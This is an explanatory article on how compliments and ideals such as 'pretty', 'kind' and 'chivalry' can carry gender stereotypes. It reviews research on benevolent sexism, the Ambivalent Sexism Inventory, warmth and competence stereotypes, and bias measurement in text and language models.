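# Gender stereotypes in neutral and positive words: how compliments such as "pretty" and ideals such as "chivalry" can carry bias

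## What does it mean for a kind word to carry a stereotype?

Gender stereotypes are beliefs about what women and men are like or should be like. Many are unflattering, but plenty are compliments, such as the beliefs that women are kind and men are brave. Psychologists have studied the flattering ones for more than thirty years, and linguists have worked out how praise can convey more than its words state. Computer scientists now search for the same beliefs in social media posts and in the output of language models, the programs that write text for chatbots. Researchers in all three fields find flattering stereotypes hard to detect from the wording because "kind", unlike a slur, is a good thing to call anybody.

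Consider four remarks:

- "She is pretty."
- "She is smart for a girl."
- "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished."
- "He was chivalrous enough to carry her laptop."

"She is pretty" describes one woman's looks and implies nothing about other women. "She is smart for a girl" also praises one person, but it compares her with girls in general, and most hearers will gather that the speaker doesn't expect much of them. Someone who calls women delicate flowers makes a claim about every woman and tells everyone else how to treat them. Psychologists call this outlook benevolent sexism, which *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) describes as crediting women as a class with admired traits, such as purity or delicacy, in a way that justifies restricting their roles.

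In the laptop remark, unlike the others, the speaker praises a man and offers no opinion about women. But "chivalrous" describes men's courtesy towards women, and a laptop weighs only a kilo or two, so the woman probably could have carried it herself. The speaker would probably have called a female colleague "helpful" for doing the same thing, and "chivalrous" would have sounded like a joke if the man had carried the laptop for another man.

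### Flattering beliefs about groups

A stereotype can be descriptive (what members of a group are like) or prescriptive (what they should be like), and many are both. Koenig (2018), in *Comparing Prescriptive and Descriptive Gender Stereotypes About Children, Adults, and the Elderly*, measured the two separately. Across three studies, 348 Americans rated how typical and how desirable 21 characteristics were for males and females of various ages. Koenig counted a characteristic as prescriptive for one sex if people rated it as desirable for that sex and the desirability ratings for the two sexes differed by more than 0.4 standard deviations. A matching rule identified what each sex should avoid. For adults, participants thought women should be warm and caring and avoid being dominant, while men should be independent and assertive and avoid being weak, emotional or shy. The rules for men were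 more restrictive overall.

People are surprised when a woman doesn't fit their beliefs about how women are, but when she goes against their beliefs about how women should be, they get angry and may dislike her or decline to hire her. Calling a woman kind can be a plain observation, but the same compliment can also reward her for doing what women are supposed to do.

A positive stereotype credits a group with a good quality. New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) discussed an example from Harry Reid, then the Democratic leader in the US Senate, who had spoken of women's patience while talking about Hillary Clinton and the presidency. The remark was friendly, but it gave no information about Clinton herself, and it made sense only if a candidate's sex affects how well she would lead.

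Beliefs like Reid's tend to escape criticism. Siy and Cheryan (2016) note that psychologists commonly define prejudice as a negative evaluation of a person or group, which excludes favourable beliefs. Over several decades, people have become less willing to voice negative stereotypes, but this change has largely not extended to positive ones. Language models now show a similar pattern. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) tested models with fill-in-the-blank prompts that tied social groups to flattering or unflattering descriptions. When the groups were racial, the models refused 13.6% of the unflattering prompts and only 3.4% of the flattering ones.

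How pleasant a text sounds is separate from the belief it conveys. This pleasantness is usually called sentiment, and software often scores it from the words. *StereoSet* (2020), a collection of sentences for testing language models for stereotypes, reports that a sentiment classifier labeled 59% of its stereotypes positive, compared with 67% of the sentences that contradicted a stereotype. The 59% is inflated because the classifier had no neutral category and labeled neutral sentences such as "My housekeeper is a Mexican" positive. Even so, screening the collection for negative language would miss more than half of its stereotypes.

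Some researchers have tried to score respect instead. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) uses a measure called regard, which is meant to track how a text makes a group look to others. Sentiment software often rates "The man worked as a pimp" as neutral, while the regard classifier rates it as negative. Regard therefore helps with bland sentences that degrade someone, but it is less clearly useful for the "delicate flowers" example, where the speaker seems to hold women in very high regard.

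A message can also be hostile to a woman without expressing a stereotype about women. *People Make Better Edits* (2023) contains instructions for labelling posts as sexist or not. Under those instructions, "women are the best home cooks", a compliment that expresses a belief about women, can count as sexist. An obscene message calling a woman named Jane stupid does not clearly count, because nothing in it ties the abuse to her being a woman.

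### Liked and not respected

A belief that makes a group look good can still be objectionable. The most influential explanation, known as the stereotype content model, is that people judge groups on two scales and can rate a group high on one and low on the other. In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) named the scales warmth and competence. When people meet strangers, they want to know what the strangers intend (warmth) and whether they are able to carry it out (competence).

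To test this, the researchers asked 73 students and 38 other adults, mostly from Massachusetts, to rate 23 groups from 1 to 5 on traits such as "sincere" and "intelligent". They asked the raters to report how American society sees each group, not their own views. Students rated housewives 1.48 points higher on warmth than on competence. Feminists were rated 1.02 points higher on competence than on warmth, and businesswomen 0.90 points higher. The groups rated most like housewives were elderly people and blind people. In the students' ratings, that cluster was liked but not respected, averaging 3.62 for warmth and 2.49 for competence.

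Fiske and colleagues also found that a group's perceived status predicted its perceived competence almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98 across groups in the student sample). Groups that seemed to compete with the raters' own were rated less warm (a correlation of −0.68), though this link was much weaker when calculated rater by rater. The researchers argue from this that mixed stereotypes are useful to high-status groups, because seeing a group as less competent explains its low status, and seeing it as warm rewards it for not making trouble. The surveys show that mixed stereotypes exist and follow status, but it would take experiments on the people who receive the flattery to show that it keeps them in place.

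The sharp trade-off between warmth and competence applied more to particular types of women, the housewife and the feminist, than to women in general. When a later sample of 148 students rated "women" in general, women fell in the cluster that scored high on both scales, and their warmth score was only 0.44 points above their competence score. Men scored 1.09 points higher on competence than on warmth. However, 111 of the 148 raters were women, and people tend to rate their own group well.

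*Gender Stereotypes Have Changed* (Eagly, Nater and colleagues, 2019) combined 16 nationally representative US polls from 1946 to 2018, with 30,093 respondents in all. The polls asked whether a trait was more true of women, more true of men or equally true of both. Over time, people increasingly credited women with affection and compassion, while men's lead in ambition and decisiveness did not shrink. Opinion also shifted on competence. *Women No Longer Regarded as Less Competent Than Men*, a summary from Northwestern IPR, at the lead author's university, reports that in April 2018 86% of respondents called the sexes equally intelligent, 9% picked women and 5% picked men. "Equally" is the polite answer, and these polls asked for people's own beliefs, whereas the 2002 surveys asked about society's. But if the polls are roughly right, Americans are now more reluctant to credit women in general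 with drive than with intelligence.

Researchers who study texts turn these scales into lists of words. Communal words describe warmth and care for others, such as "kind" and "supportive". Agentic words describe ability, drive and leadership, such as "expert" and "ambitious". The lists vary, and they combine different kinds of traits. *Viewing entrepreneurship through a goal congruity lens* uses a list with 19 communal attributes, including "honest" and "emotional", and 27 agentic ones, of which seven concern competence ("clever", "capable") and thirteen concern dominance ("assertive", "competitive"). Eagly and colleagues treat competence and agency separately, and their results support this because public opinion on the two has changed in different ways. When a study reports that men receive more agentic words, it therefore helps to know whether the gap is in words like "clever" or words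 like "assertive".

"Pretty" is on neither the communal nor the agentic word list. *Linda's Cars versus Dominik's Dolls* notes that stereotypes cover looks and behaviour as well as character. Counting only the words on those lists therefore misses much of the praise women get.

### The word, the sentence and the pile of letters

Bias can occur at three levels: in the meaning of a word, in how words are used in one sentence, or in how words are distributed across many texts. Much confusion about whether a compliment is sexist comes from people talking about different levels.

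When a stereotype is part of a word's meaning, it is present every time the word is used. "Chivalrous" is one example. *Gender Bias in Text* (2022), which sorts biased language into types, gives the example of "cookie" as a name for a lovely woman, a metaphor that describes her as a treat. Few words of praise are like this. "Kind", "pretty", "smart" and "supportive" have no belief about women built into their meaning, so a list of banned words would be the wrong tool for them.

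At the level of the sentence, ordinary words combine into a statement that only makes sense given a stereotype. Examples in *Gender Bias in Text* include "Senators need their wives to support them throughout their campaigns" and "The event was kid-friendly for all the mothers working in the company". Neither contains a harsh or especially warm word, but the speaker assumes that senators are men with wives to help them, or that children are their mothers' responsibility. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, call this contextual bias. A reader can't detect it from grammar alone and needs background knowledge about who usually does what. "Smart for a girl" and the delicate flowers example belong at this level too.

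The level of distribution is harder to see, because there may be nothing wrong with any single text. Suppose someone collects 100 reference letters about women and 100 about men, and counts how many contain each type of praise. These numbers are invented:

| Letters that contain | About women (100) | About men (100) |
|---|---|---|
| "kind", "warm" or similar | 55 | 35 |
| "brilliant", "expert" or similar | 22 | 38 |
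| "hardworking" or similar | 49 | 50 |

None of the 55 letters that call a woman kind is objectionable on its own. She may well be kind, and 35 of the men got the same compliment. The pattern appears only in the totals, and it is too large to put down to chance. If referees used these words equally often for both sexes, a gap of more than about 14 letters in any one row would occur less than one time in twenty.

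That still doesn't prove that the referees treated women and men differently. Suppose 70 of the women and 30 of the men were applying for nursing posts, and everyone else for engineering posts. Suppose also that referees ignore sex and call 70% of nursing applicants and 20% of engineering applicants kind. Then 49 + 6 = 55 women and 21 + 14 = 35 men would get letters calling them kind, as in the table. (Rates of 10% and 50% reproduce the row for "brilliant".) A fair comparison needs candidates with similar records applying for similar jobs, and real studies differ a lot in how closely they match candidates.

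The totals can matter even when the explanation is innocent. Anyone who read all 200 letters would come to associate "kind" with women and "brilliant" with men. Eagly and colleagues favour the view that gender stereotypes form this way, because people see women and men in different roles and infer that they have different natures. A language model trained on such letters can pick up the same association. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), an early paper on gender bias in software that represents words as numbers, argues that even a flattering link, such as the one between women and "attractive", can lead to discrimination if it weakens the link between women and "professional".

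Checking answers one at a time can miss such patterns. *StereoTales* (2026) reports that models such as Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 reach the ceiling of a standard fairness test, but that harmful stereotypes are still widespread in the stories current models write.

Most uses of "pretty" and "kind" carry no bias at any of these levels. People who call a friend kind generally mean that she is kind, and a parent who tells a daughter she looks pretty is not ranking the sexes. When such words do carry a stereotype, it usually comes from the context. It may come from a phrase like "for a girl", or from a plural that attributes one woman's virtue to women in general. Sometimes it comes from what the praise displaces, as when someone writing a reference for a surgeon praises her lovely manner at length but never discusses her operations.

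## What is benevolent sexism, and how is it measured?

The remark that women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished resembles a statement in the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (ASI), a psychological questionnaire that Peter Glick and Susan Fiske published in 1996: "Women should be cherished and protected by men." *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory* also proposed a theory of why people hold such beliefs, and divided sexism into two parts. Hostile sexism consists of openly negative beliefs about women, such as that they are incompetent or manipulative. Benevolent sexism consists of beliefs that feel favourable to the person who holds them but cast women as pure, delicate or in need of men's protection.

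The theory starts from the fact that men have held most of the political and economic power in nearly every society, yet heterosexual men depend on women for love, sex, children and much of the work at home. Other dominant groups can often keep their distance from the people they dominate, but most men can't and don't want to live apart from women. Glick and Fiske argue that power encourages hostile beliefs, because people at the top have a reason to disparage anyone who might displace them. Dependence also encourages benevolent beliefs, because a man who relies on a woman has a reason to treasure her and to want her to stay in the role he relies on.

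One man can hold both sets of beliefs without feeling conflicted, because he usually applies them to different women. Mikołajczak and Pietrzak (2014), in *Ambivalent Sexism and Religion*, describe warmth towards women in traditional roles and suspicion towards women who try to leave them. A man might adore his wife, who stays at home with the children, and resent the woman who runs his department. The Psychologist, a British magazine, quotes Glick and Fiske's description of sexism as "a special case of prejudice marked by a deep ambivalence", which departed from the usual definition of prejudice.

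### Three components, each with two forms

Glick and Fiske trace the ambivalence to three sources, and each has a hostile and a benevolent form.

Paternalism concerns power. Dominative paternalism is the belief that men should be in charge of women, much as parents are in charge of children. Protective paternalism is the belief that men should look after women, as in the questionnaire item "A good woman should be set on a pedestal by her man." The two can lead to the same decision. For example, a manager might give a difficult client to a man instead of a woman because they think she can't handle the client, or because they want to spare her the unpleasantness.

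Gender differentiation concerns what the sexes are like. The competitive form is the belief that men are better at the things that bring status, and the complementary form is the belief that women have fine qualities that men lack: "Women, compared to men, tend to have a superior moral sensibility." These qualities tend to suit caring for a family better than running a company, so someone can sincerely admire them and still think of leadership as men's work.

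The third component is heterosexuality. Heterosexual hostility is the belief that women use sex to control men. Its benevolent counterpart, heterosexual intimacy, is the belief that a man is incomplete without a woman, as in "Every man ought to have a woman he adores." This is probably the hardest of the three to recognise as sexist, because it sounds romantic. The objection is that it values women for what they do for men. No item on the questionnaire describes a woman as incomplete without a man.

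### How the questionnaire works

The *Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (ASI)* entry in EMERGE, a collection of survey measures at the University of California San Diego, lists all 22 statements. Eleven measure hostile sexism ("Women are too easily offended"). The other eleven measure benevolent sexism, with four on protective paternalism, three on complementary differentiation and four on heterosexual intimacy. Respondents rate each statement from 0 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), with no neutral option. Six statements express the non-sexist view, so researchers subtract those answers from 5. For example, someone who slightly agrees (3) that women need not be rescued first in a disaster gets a 2. Each subscale's score is the average of its eleven answers.

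Researchers sometimes average all 22 ASI items, but the combined score can hide the difference between hostile and benevolent sexism, which the ASI was designed to measure. A person who resents women and scores 4 for hostile sexism and 1 for benevolent sexism gets the same average, 2.5, as a person who wants to protect women and has the opposite scores.

Glick and Fiske tested the questionnaire in six studies with 2,250 respondents and found that the two subscales correlate positively. Many later studies agree. *The Global Decline in Sexism* (2025), a meta-analysis, pools earlier research covering 1,097 samples from 81 countries. In a check that left out the many samples from Spain, the correlation between the subscales was 0.55 for women and 0.40 for men, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among 180 Polish train passengers, Mikołajczak and Pietrzak found correlations of 0.58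 for women and 0.32 for men.

These links are substantial but have many exceptions. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.40 implies that about 63% of men with above-average hostile sexism also have above-average benevolent sexism, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. For women, the figure would be about 69%.

Part of the correlation may come from some people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they read. The six reversed items help to cancel this out, but Mikołajczak and Pietrzak reworded them so that agreement always counted as sexist, as an earlier cross-national study had recommended. With that wording, a habit of agreeing raises both scores and makes hostile and benevolent sexism look more closely related than they are.

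### If people like women, where is the prejudice?

In questionnaire studies described in 1994 by Alice Eagly and Antonio Mladinic, American students of both sexes associated more good qualities with women than with men, and female students did so more strongly. Eagly and Mladinic called this the "women are wonderful" effect. It seems hard to reconcile with the view that sexism is dislike of women. Later research suggests that the effect depends on age. In a 2025 meta-analysis by Angela Shakeri and Michael North, described in PsyPost's *New research reveals aging shifts gender stereotypes in unexpected ways*, people rated young and middle-aged women above men of the same age but rated older women and men about equally. The pooled studies came from Western countries, so the pattern may be different elsewhere.

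Ambivalent sexism theory explains women's higher ratings by looking at which good qualities people attribute to them. In their 2022 review, *Benevolent and hostile sexism in a shifting global context*, Barreto and Doyle note that people mostly praise women for being sociable and nice, and praise men more for the ability and drive that bring status. On this view, women's higher ratings reflect benevolent sexism averaged over all women and all good qualities. The theory also predicts that people's warmth toward a woman will depend on her role. Barreto and Doyle report that people high in benevolent sexism think especially well of housewives, while people high in hostile sexism think badly of feminists and women with careers.

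This explanation is now harder to defend in its original form. In the American polls described earlier, most people now call the sexes equally intelligent, so a belief that women are nice but not very bright can no longer explain much there. A current version would have to rest on the remaining gap in perceived ambition and decisiveness, arguing that people like women and consider them capable but still think of men when they picture someone in charge.

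### Sexism and inequality across countries

If benevolent beliefs help to keep women in subordinate roles, they should be more common where women are worse off. Glick, Fiske and colleagues tested this in a study from 2000 that covered 15,000 men and women in 19 countries. They found that hostile and benevolent sexism were recognisable as separate attitudes across the countries, and that countries with a high average on one tended to have a high average on the other. Both averages were higher in countries with more gender inequality, as measured by United Nations indicators.

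This link doesn't show that benevolent sexism causes inequality, for several reasons:

- Something else may cause both. Barreto and Doyle point out that hostile sexism is strongest in countries with less wealth, health and education, and poverty could plausibly encourage traditional beliefs and also limit women's options.
- Inequality may cause the beliefs. Barreto and Doyle cite research in which having more children predicted stronger benevolent sexism two years later, while benevolent sexism did not predict having more children. People may take on traditional roles first and come to approve of them afterwards.
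- Nineteen is a small number of countries. A correlation across 19 cases has to exceed about 0.46 before researchers can rule out chance by the usual standard, and the respondents weren't representative of their countries.

Data collected over time can help show whether sexism or inequality came first. *Sexism and Gender Inequality Across 57 Societies* (2011) used representative surveys and found that sexism predicted later increases in inequality. But the survey questions were about women in positions of power, so they are a stand-in for hostile sexism and provide little evidence about benevolent sexism.

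Recent evidence is mixed on how benevolent sexism relates to inequality. Zawisza and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29,518 people, mostly students, in 62 countries, using a short version of the ASI with three items for each form of sexism. Both forms were again more common in less equal countries. In *The Global Decline in Sexism*, by contrast, men's hostile sexism was associated with more inequality, but their benevolent sexism was associated with less. The same analysis did not support the idea that inequality makes people more sexist.

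The statistical methods might explain the disagreement. Zawisza and colleagues tested hostile and benevolent sexism separately because their national averages are so closely correlated. When both are in one model, the weaker one's estimated effect can change sign, because the model then estimates what benevolent sexism adds among countries with equal levels of hostile sexism. The samples also differ. In the meta-analysis, 39% of the samples came from the United States, and most of the others came from countries more equal than the world average. Whatever the reason for the disagreement, national averages are weak evidence that benevolent sexism harms women, and experiments on individuals are better evidence.

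Men usually score higher than women on both subscales, but in the 2000 study, women unexpectedly scored higher than men on benevolent sexism in the four countries with the most hostile sexism. Glick and colleagues compare this to a protection racket, because women have more reason to want a protector where many men are hostile. Zawisza and colleagues found the same reversal in six of their ten most hostile countries. The meta-analysis found it in seven of ten, but its margins of error were too wide to support any conclusion.

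Both kinds of sexism seem to be slowly declining. Without the Spanish samples, men's benevolent sexism scores fell by about 0.02 points a year between 1996 and 2023, or roughly half a point on the six-point scale. Women's scores fell about half as fast, and that decline could have been due to chance.

### What the research adds up to

For *A systematic review of the ambivalent sexism literature* (2023), Bareket and Fiske screened 1,870 articles and reviewed 654 of them in full. They sorted the research into social ideologies, violence, the workplace, stereotypes and intimate relationships. Their main conclusion is that hostile sexism protects men's power, while benevolent sexism protects traditional roles. People express hostile sexism most when a woman seems to threaten men's power or to use her sexuality. Benevolent sexism depends more on whether a woman behaves as a wife, mother or carer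 is expected to.

In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Bareket and Fiske compare benevolent and hostile sexism to a carrot and a stick. They also report that few researchers have tested ways to reduce ambivalent sexism, which combines the two, and that hostile sexism may be easier to change than benevolent sexism.

The review is good evidence that the two subscales predict different things, which they wouldn't do if benevolent sexism were just a milder version of hostile sexism. It is weaker evidence that the two kinds of sexism form a coordinated system for controlling women. Most people who think men should pay for dinner aren't trying to control women, and a belief can be useful to men without existing for that reason. The review also covers only studies that used the ASI, so it can't show whether a different questionnaire would have produced different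 results. Fiske also helped create both the theory and the ASI.

### Tradition, religion or good manners?

Critics can reasonably question whether the benevolent items measure sexism. A respondent might agree that women should be cherished because he thinks everyone should be, and the scale has no item about cherishing men. Another item states only that people can often be happy without a romantic partner of the other sex, and doesn't mention women. Anyone who disagrees with it scores higher on benevolent sexism, including a woman who simply believes that most people are happier in a couple.

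Politeness probably explains some agreement with individual items, but it is a poor explanation for the scale as a whole. All three items on complementary differentiation compare women with men, and believing that women have better taste isn't a matter of manners. If the scale mostly measured courtesy, high scorers should also be less hostile towards women, but they tend to be more hostile.

Religion and tradition are more serious alternative explanations for benevolent sexism scores. Sobiecki (2024), in *The relationship between religiosity and ambivalent sexism*, pooled earlier studies and found that religious people score higher on both subscales, with a correlation of about 0.29 for benevolent sexism and 0.19 for hostile sexism. Barreto and Doyle report that political conservatism explains more of the variation in ambivalent sexism than a person's sex does. Benevolent sexism is most closely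 associated with right-wing authoritarianism, an outlook that combines a sense of danger with a desire for security.

A survey of Polish train passengers suggests that traditional values may link religion to benevolent sexism. Mikołajczak and Pietrzak asked passengers travelling from Warsaw to Kraków and Lublin about church attendance, values and sexism. More religious passengers placed more weight on tradition, conformity and security, and passengers with those values scored higher for benevolent sexism. Once the researchers had accounted for hostile sexism, age and education, religiosity predicted benevolent sexism directly among women but not among men. It didn't predict hostile sexism in either sex. Because everyone answered only once, the survey can't show whether religion shapes people's values or people with traditional values stay in church.

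Defenders of the ASI reply that its overlap with religiosity is modest, since a correlation of 0.29 means that religiosity accounts for only about 8% of the differences in benevolent sexism. They also reply that the theory predicts some overlap, because benevolent sexism is supposed to be a belief in traditional roles for women. The second reply is right, but it concedes something to the critics, because people who agree on what the scale measures can still disagree about whether to call it sexism, depending on whether they think those roles are unfair to women. A high score also doesn't show that women object to being treated this way, and many say they like it.

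### Does it work for everyone?

A questionnaire can compare groups fairly only if people with the same beliefs give the same answers regardless of group. The ASI doesn't always meet this standard. Barreto and Doyle report that the benevolent subscale works poorly for Black and Latinx Americans, and that hostile and benevolent sexism are not significantly correlated among Black Americans. The items also relate to one another differently among gay, lesbian and bisexual people, which isn't surprising, since four of the eleven benevolent items concern romance between men and women.

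One response is to write new items for a particular culture. In *Gender and Sexual Orientation Differences in Sexist Attitudes Among Korean Adults*, Lee and Lee (2026) tested the Korean Multi-dimensional Sexism Inventory on 374 heterosexual and 445 non-heterosexual adults. The inventory has 24 items and covers the same three components in both hostile and benevolent forms. The answers fitted this six-part structure adequately in all four groups (heterosexual and non-heterosexual men and women). All six components correlated positively with one another, some much more strongly than others. The correlations between hostile and benevolent components ranged from 0.38 to 0.57 among heterosexual women and from 0.18 to 0.33 among heterosexual men.

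Two items failed the test of equal meaning because non-heterosexual women responded to them differently from the other groups, even after accounting for overall level of sexism. Lee and Lee suggest that the cause was the strong wording and a reference to military service, which is compulsory for Korean men and contentious in arguments about equality. The groups became comparable once the researchers allowed for those two items.

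The Korean results support the theory's structure more than they support the ASI, since Lee and Lee used a different questionnaire. But among non-heterosexual men, the belief that the sexes have complementary traits that suit them to different roles correlated more strongly with hostility than with the other benevolent beliefs. The correlation was about 0.6 with each hostile component, but only 0.36 with protective paternalism and 0.48 with heterosexual intimacy, a difference that researchers would miss if they reported a single benevolent score.

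### From beliefs to compliments

Even a perfect Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (ASI) would measure what people believe about women in general, which nobody can infer from a single remark. Researchers can give the questionnaire to people, and some have given it to language models, but they can't use it to score a sentence. Ramos and Barreto try to close part of this gap in *What Hostile and Benevolent Sexism Communicate about Men's and Women's Warmth and Competence*. They argue that people who voice sexist beliefs also tell their listeners what women and men are like and how they should behave, which helps keep the stereotypes going.

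That argument works best for general statements like those on the questionnaire, but most compliments are about one person. A man who scores 5 for benevolent sexism may call a colleague kind because she drove him to hospital. Another man may disagree with all eleven benevolent items and still describe every woman he recommends as "a delight to have around the office", without noticing that he has never written this about a man.

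## Is chivalry sexist if many women like it?

"Chivalrous" is one of the few words of praise whose meaning includes a belief about women, and many women want the men they date to deserve it. The word comes from the Old French *chevalerie*, which referred to knights and mounted warriors. In the Middle Ages it also came to mean a code of conduct for knights, which combined courage, loyalty to a lord, defence of the Church and, in courtly love poetry, devotion to a lady. Most of that code is now obsolete, and "chivalry" usually means men's courtesy towards women and protection of them. Mary Wollstonecraft was already complaining about it in 1792, when she wrote that she could hardly keep a straight face when a man rushed to shut a door that a lady could have reached in a step or two.

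### Courtesy with rules attached

In *The "True" Romantic*, Viki, Abrams and Hutchison (2003) use the term "paternalistic chivalry" for attitudes that are courteous towards women but also restrict what women may do during courtship. They distinguish it from ordinary politeness. For example, two men may be equally considerate on a date that the woman proposed, but while a polite man can be fine with her having asked, a paternalistically chivalrous man thinks that asking was his job and that she shouldn't have done it.

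To measure this, the researchers wrote 16 statements and asked 142 students at the University of Kent to rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. The students also completed the ASI. Some of the new statements were about courtesies, such as opening doors or paying on a first date. Others were about who may take the initiative, such as "It is not right for a woman to kiss a man first."

The researchers dropped six of the statements because they overlapped too much with the ASI's benevolent items. All six were about courtesy or protection: doors, chairs, paying (two statements), protecting a date from harassment and making sure she enjoys herself. Of the ten that remained, nine are rules about who may ask, kiss or start sex, and the tenth lets the man choose the restaurant.

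Students who scored higher for benevolent sexism agreed more with these ten rules (a standardised coefficient of 0.36, where 0 means no link). Hostile sexism and the student's sex made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for benevolent sexism. Together, the three factors explained about 19% of the differences in students' agreement with the rules.

This is decent evidence that people who want men to cherish women also tend to want women to wait for men to make the first move. It is weaker evidence about courtesy, because the final scale has almost no items about it. A man who always opens doors for his girlfriend and was happy that she kissed him first would get a low score.

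### The argument against chivalry

The case for calling chivalry sexist has three premises:

- Chivalrous men help people according to their sex and not their need.
- Helping women because they are women implies that they are less able than men.
- Men offer the help on condition that women behave as women are supposed to.

If all three premises are true, a chivalrous man treats a woman much as a guardian treats a child. He helps her, but he also has a low opinion of her abilities and expects her to follow rules. The premises fit some kinds of help better than others.

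A man who holds the door for whoever is behind him meets none of them, and by Viki and colleagues' distinction he is just polite. If he does it only for women, he is treating people differently by sex, but the insult is slight at most, since nobody believes that women can't open doors. His reaction when a woman gets there first is more revealing. The custom does her no harm if he thanks her and walks through, but if he reaches past her to take the handle, he cares more about being the one who helps than about getting the door open.

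Paying for a date is harder to judge. The rule that men pay assigns the bill by sex, regardless of who earns more. It made more sense when few women had money of their own, and a man who follows it today may only want to show that he is interested. Barreto and Doyle report that people who score higher for either form of sexism are more likely to think that men should do both the asking and the paying. The dinner is conditional if the man expects something in return, and it isn't really free for a woman who feels that she owes him a second date.

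"Women and children first" is the clearest example of helping people according to their sex, and one of the ASI's benevolent items is about rescuing women before men in a disaster. When the Titanic sank in 1912, about three-quarters of the women survived and only about a fifth of the men. Women didn't have to be obedient wives to get into the lifeboats, so this help wasn't conditional on conforming. The rule doesn't have to imply that women are incompetent either, though it does group them with children. The main objection to it is that it is unfair to men. A rule based on need would favour children, someone to look after them, and anyone too ill or injured to cope in the water.

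Suppose a newspaper editor refuses to send a reporter to a war zone because she is a woman. Without asking about her training, he assumes that she would cope less well than a man, and he protects her only by keeping her in a more conventional job. She also can't refuse his protection the way she could refuse a lift home. Some women accept such limits willingly. According to Barreto and Doyle, women who score high on benevolent sexism are more likely to give up a risky job or course when a partner wants them to, particularly if he says he is protecting them.

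Barreto and Doyle describe research in which people thought a female employee less competent after seeing her receive help that left her dependent on the helper, whether or not she had asked for it. So a man may lower other people's opinion of a woman by helping her, even if he doesn't intend to.

In *Benevolent and Hostile Sexism in Social Spheres*, Mastari, Spruyt and Siongers (2019) describe men's love and protection as something women receive on the condition that they keep to traditional roles. Consistent with this, people high in benevolent sexism are more inclined to blame a woman raped by an acquaintance, and they recommend more lenient sentences for the rapist. Barreto and Doyle attribute this to a belief that a woman who enters a relationship with a man invites sexual attention.

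Protection can depend on race too. In research on police shootings of robbery suspects, benevolent sexism led people to see white women as more feminine than Black women. They then blamed the officer more than the suspect when she was white, but not when she was Black.

The argument therefore applies strongly to protection that a woman can't refuse or that she loses by misbehaving, but only weakly to small courtesies, especially when the man would accept the same ones from her.

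### Why chivalry passes for kindness

Carrying someone's shopping doesn't fit most people's idea of a sexist. In *The burden of benevolent sexism*, Barreto and Ellemers (2005) told 235 men and women that a group of men or a group of women held either hostile or benevolent sexist beliefs. Participants were less likely to call the benevolent group sexist, and the analysis suggested this was because they liked that group more. Barreto and Ellemers argue that people have a mental picture of a sexist, and that a likeable person doesn't match it.

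In *Flattering to Deceive* (2018), Hopkins-Doyle, Sutton and colleagues found a similar gap for behaviour. They asked 219 British women to rate how sexist they found either benevolent acts, such as a man insisting on paying for his girlfriend's meals, or hostile ones, such as using insulting names for women. Whether the acts were benevolent or hostile explained 65% of the variation in the ratings.

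In another of their experiments, 296 Americans read about a man named Mike. Some read that he went out of his way to hold heavy doors for women and did similar things, while a comparison group read that he had called a female colleague ignorant over her politics. Readers thought the chivalrous Mike was less hostile to women and more supportive of gender equality. His average rating on equality was higher than roughly 80% of the comparison group's ratings, though some of that gap may be due to the insult rather than the chivalry. But the inference that chivalrous men are less hostile to women is wrong on average, since benevolent and hostile sexism tend to go together.

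In the 2026 thesis *When Is Sexism Seen as Sexist?*, Montesclaros surveyed 220 people in New Zealand and found that they still recognised hostile sexism more readily than benevolent sexism.

### Do women see the drawbacks?

Hopkins-Doyle and colleagues describe two explanations for why women accept benevolent sexism. One is that women knowingly accept chivalry as compensation for having less power. The other is that its warmth misleads them about its effects. Gul and Kupfer (2019), in *Benevolent Sexism and Mate Preferences*, tested whether women notice the drawbacks. Across five studies, they described two men to 782 women, one with benevolently sexist attitudes or behaviour and one without, and asked how attractive and how patronising each man was. The percentages below show how much of the variation in the ratings depended on which man the women were judging.

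| Who took part | What the descriptions covered | Attractive | Patronising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 233 students | Attitudes | 24% | 16% |
| 178 women online | Attitudes, with the other man made less cold | 3% | 12% |
| 114 women online | Behaviour at work | 39% | 10% |
| 104 women online | Behaviour at work, with the other man made more clearly egalitarian | 45% | No significant difference |
| 153 students | Attitudes, with both men wanting a serious relationship | 4% | 29% |

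In all five studies, the women found the benevolent man more attractive than the other man, and in four they also found him more patronising. Women with more feminist views also preferred him, but less strongly. In the first study, they rated him 4.76 out of 7 as a potential partner and the other man 3.83, while women with less feminist views rated the two men 5.46 and 3.19.

However, the preference for benevolent *attitudes* was small once the other man sounded less cold or was equally keen on a relationship. The large preferences were for *behaviour*, such as offering a coat, carrying heavy boxes and helping with a computer program. In the version where the other man was clearly egalitarian, he did his half of the work and left the woman to do hers. The women were choosing between a man who helped and a man who didn't, so they may just have liked the help. To find out whether they like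 chivalry in particular, researchers would need to add a man who carries boxes for men and women alike.

These results don't contradict Barreto and Ellemers. Gul and Kupfer asked women directly how patronising a man would be, and a woman who is asked this can notice that a man is patronising without thinking of him as sexist. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that chivalry simply fools women.

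Women's approval of a courtesy is good evidence that it is welcome, but it doesn't show that the rule behind it is fair. A woman can like it when her boyfriend pays for dinner and still object when her boss decides which jobs are too dangerous for her, even if both men act on the belief that men should look after women. However, Gul and Kupfer reasonably argue that discouraging women from liking benevolent men could do some harm, because having the kind of partner one wants matters a good deal for happiness.

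### Commitment or protection?

Gul and Kupfer think that women read benevolent behaviour as a sign that a man is willing to protect them, provide for them and stay. Their evolutionary explanation is that pregnancy and breastfeeding take a lot of time and energy, so women who chose helpful partners may have left more descendants. Their social explanation is that where women earn less than men, they gain more from a partner who shares his income.

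In the studies, the benevolent man's apparent willingness to invest statistically explained much of his appeal as a partner, even after the researchers accounted for how warm he seemed. But the women rated his attractiveness and commitment in the same sitting, so being attracted to him may have led them to expect loyalty.

Among 413 girls in Flemish secondary schools, Mastari and colleagues found that those in a relationship agreed more with benevolent sexism than those who were not. The girls answered only once, so the study can't show whether they picked up the beliefs from having a boyfriend or held them already.

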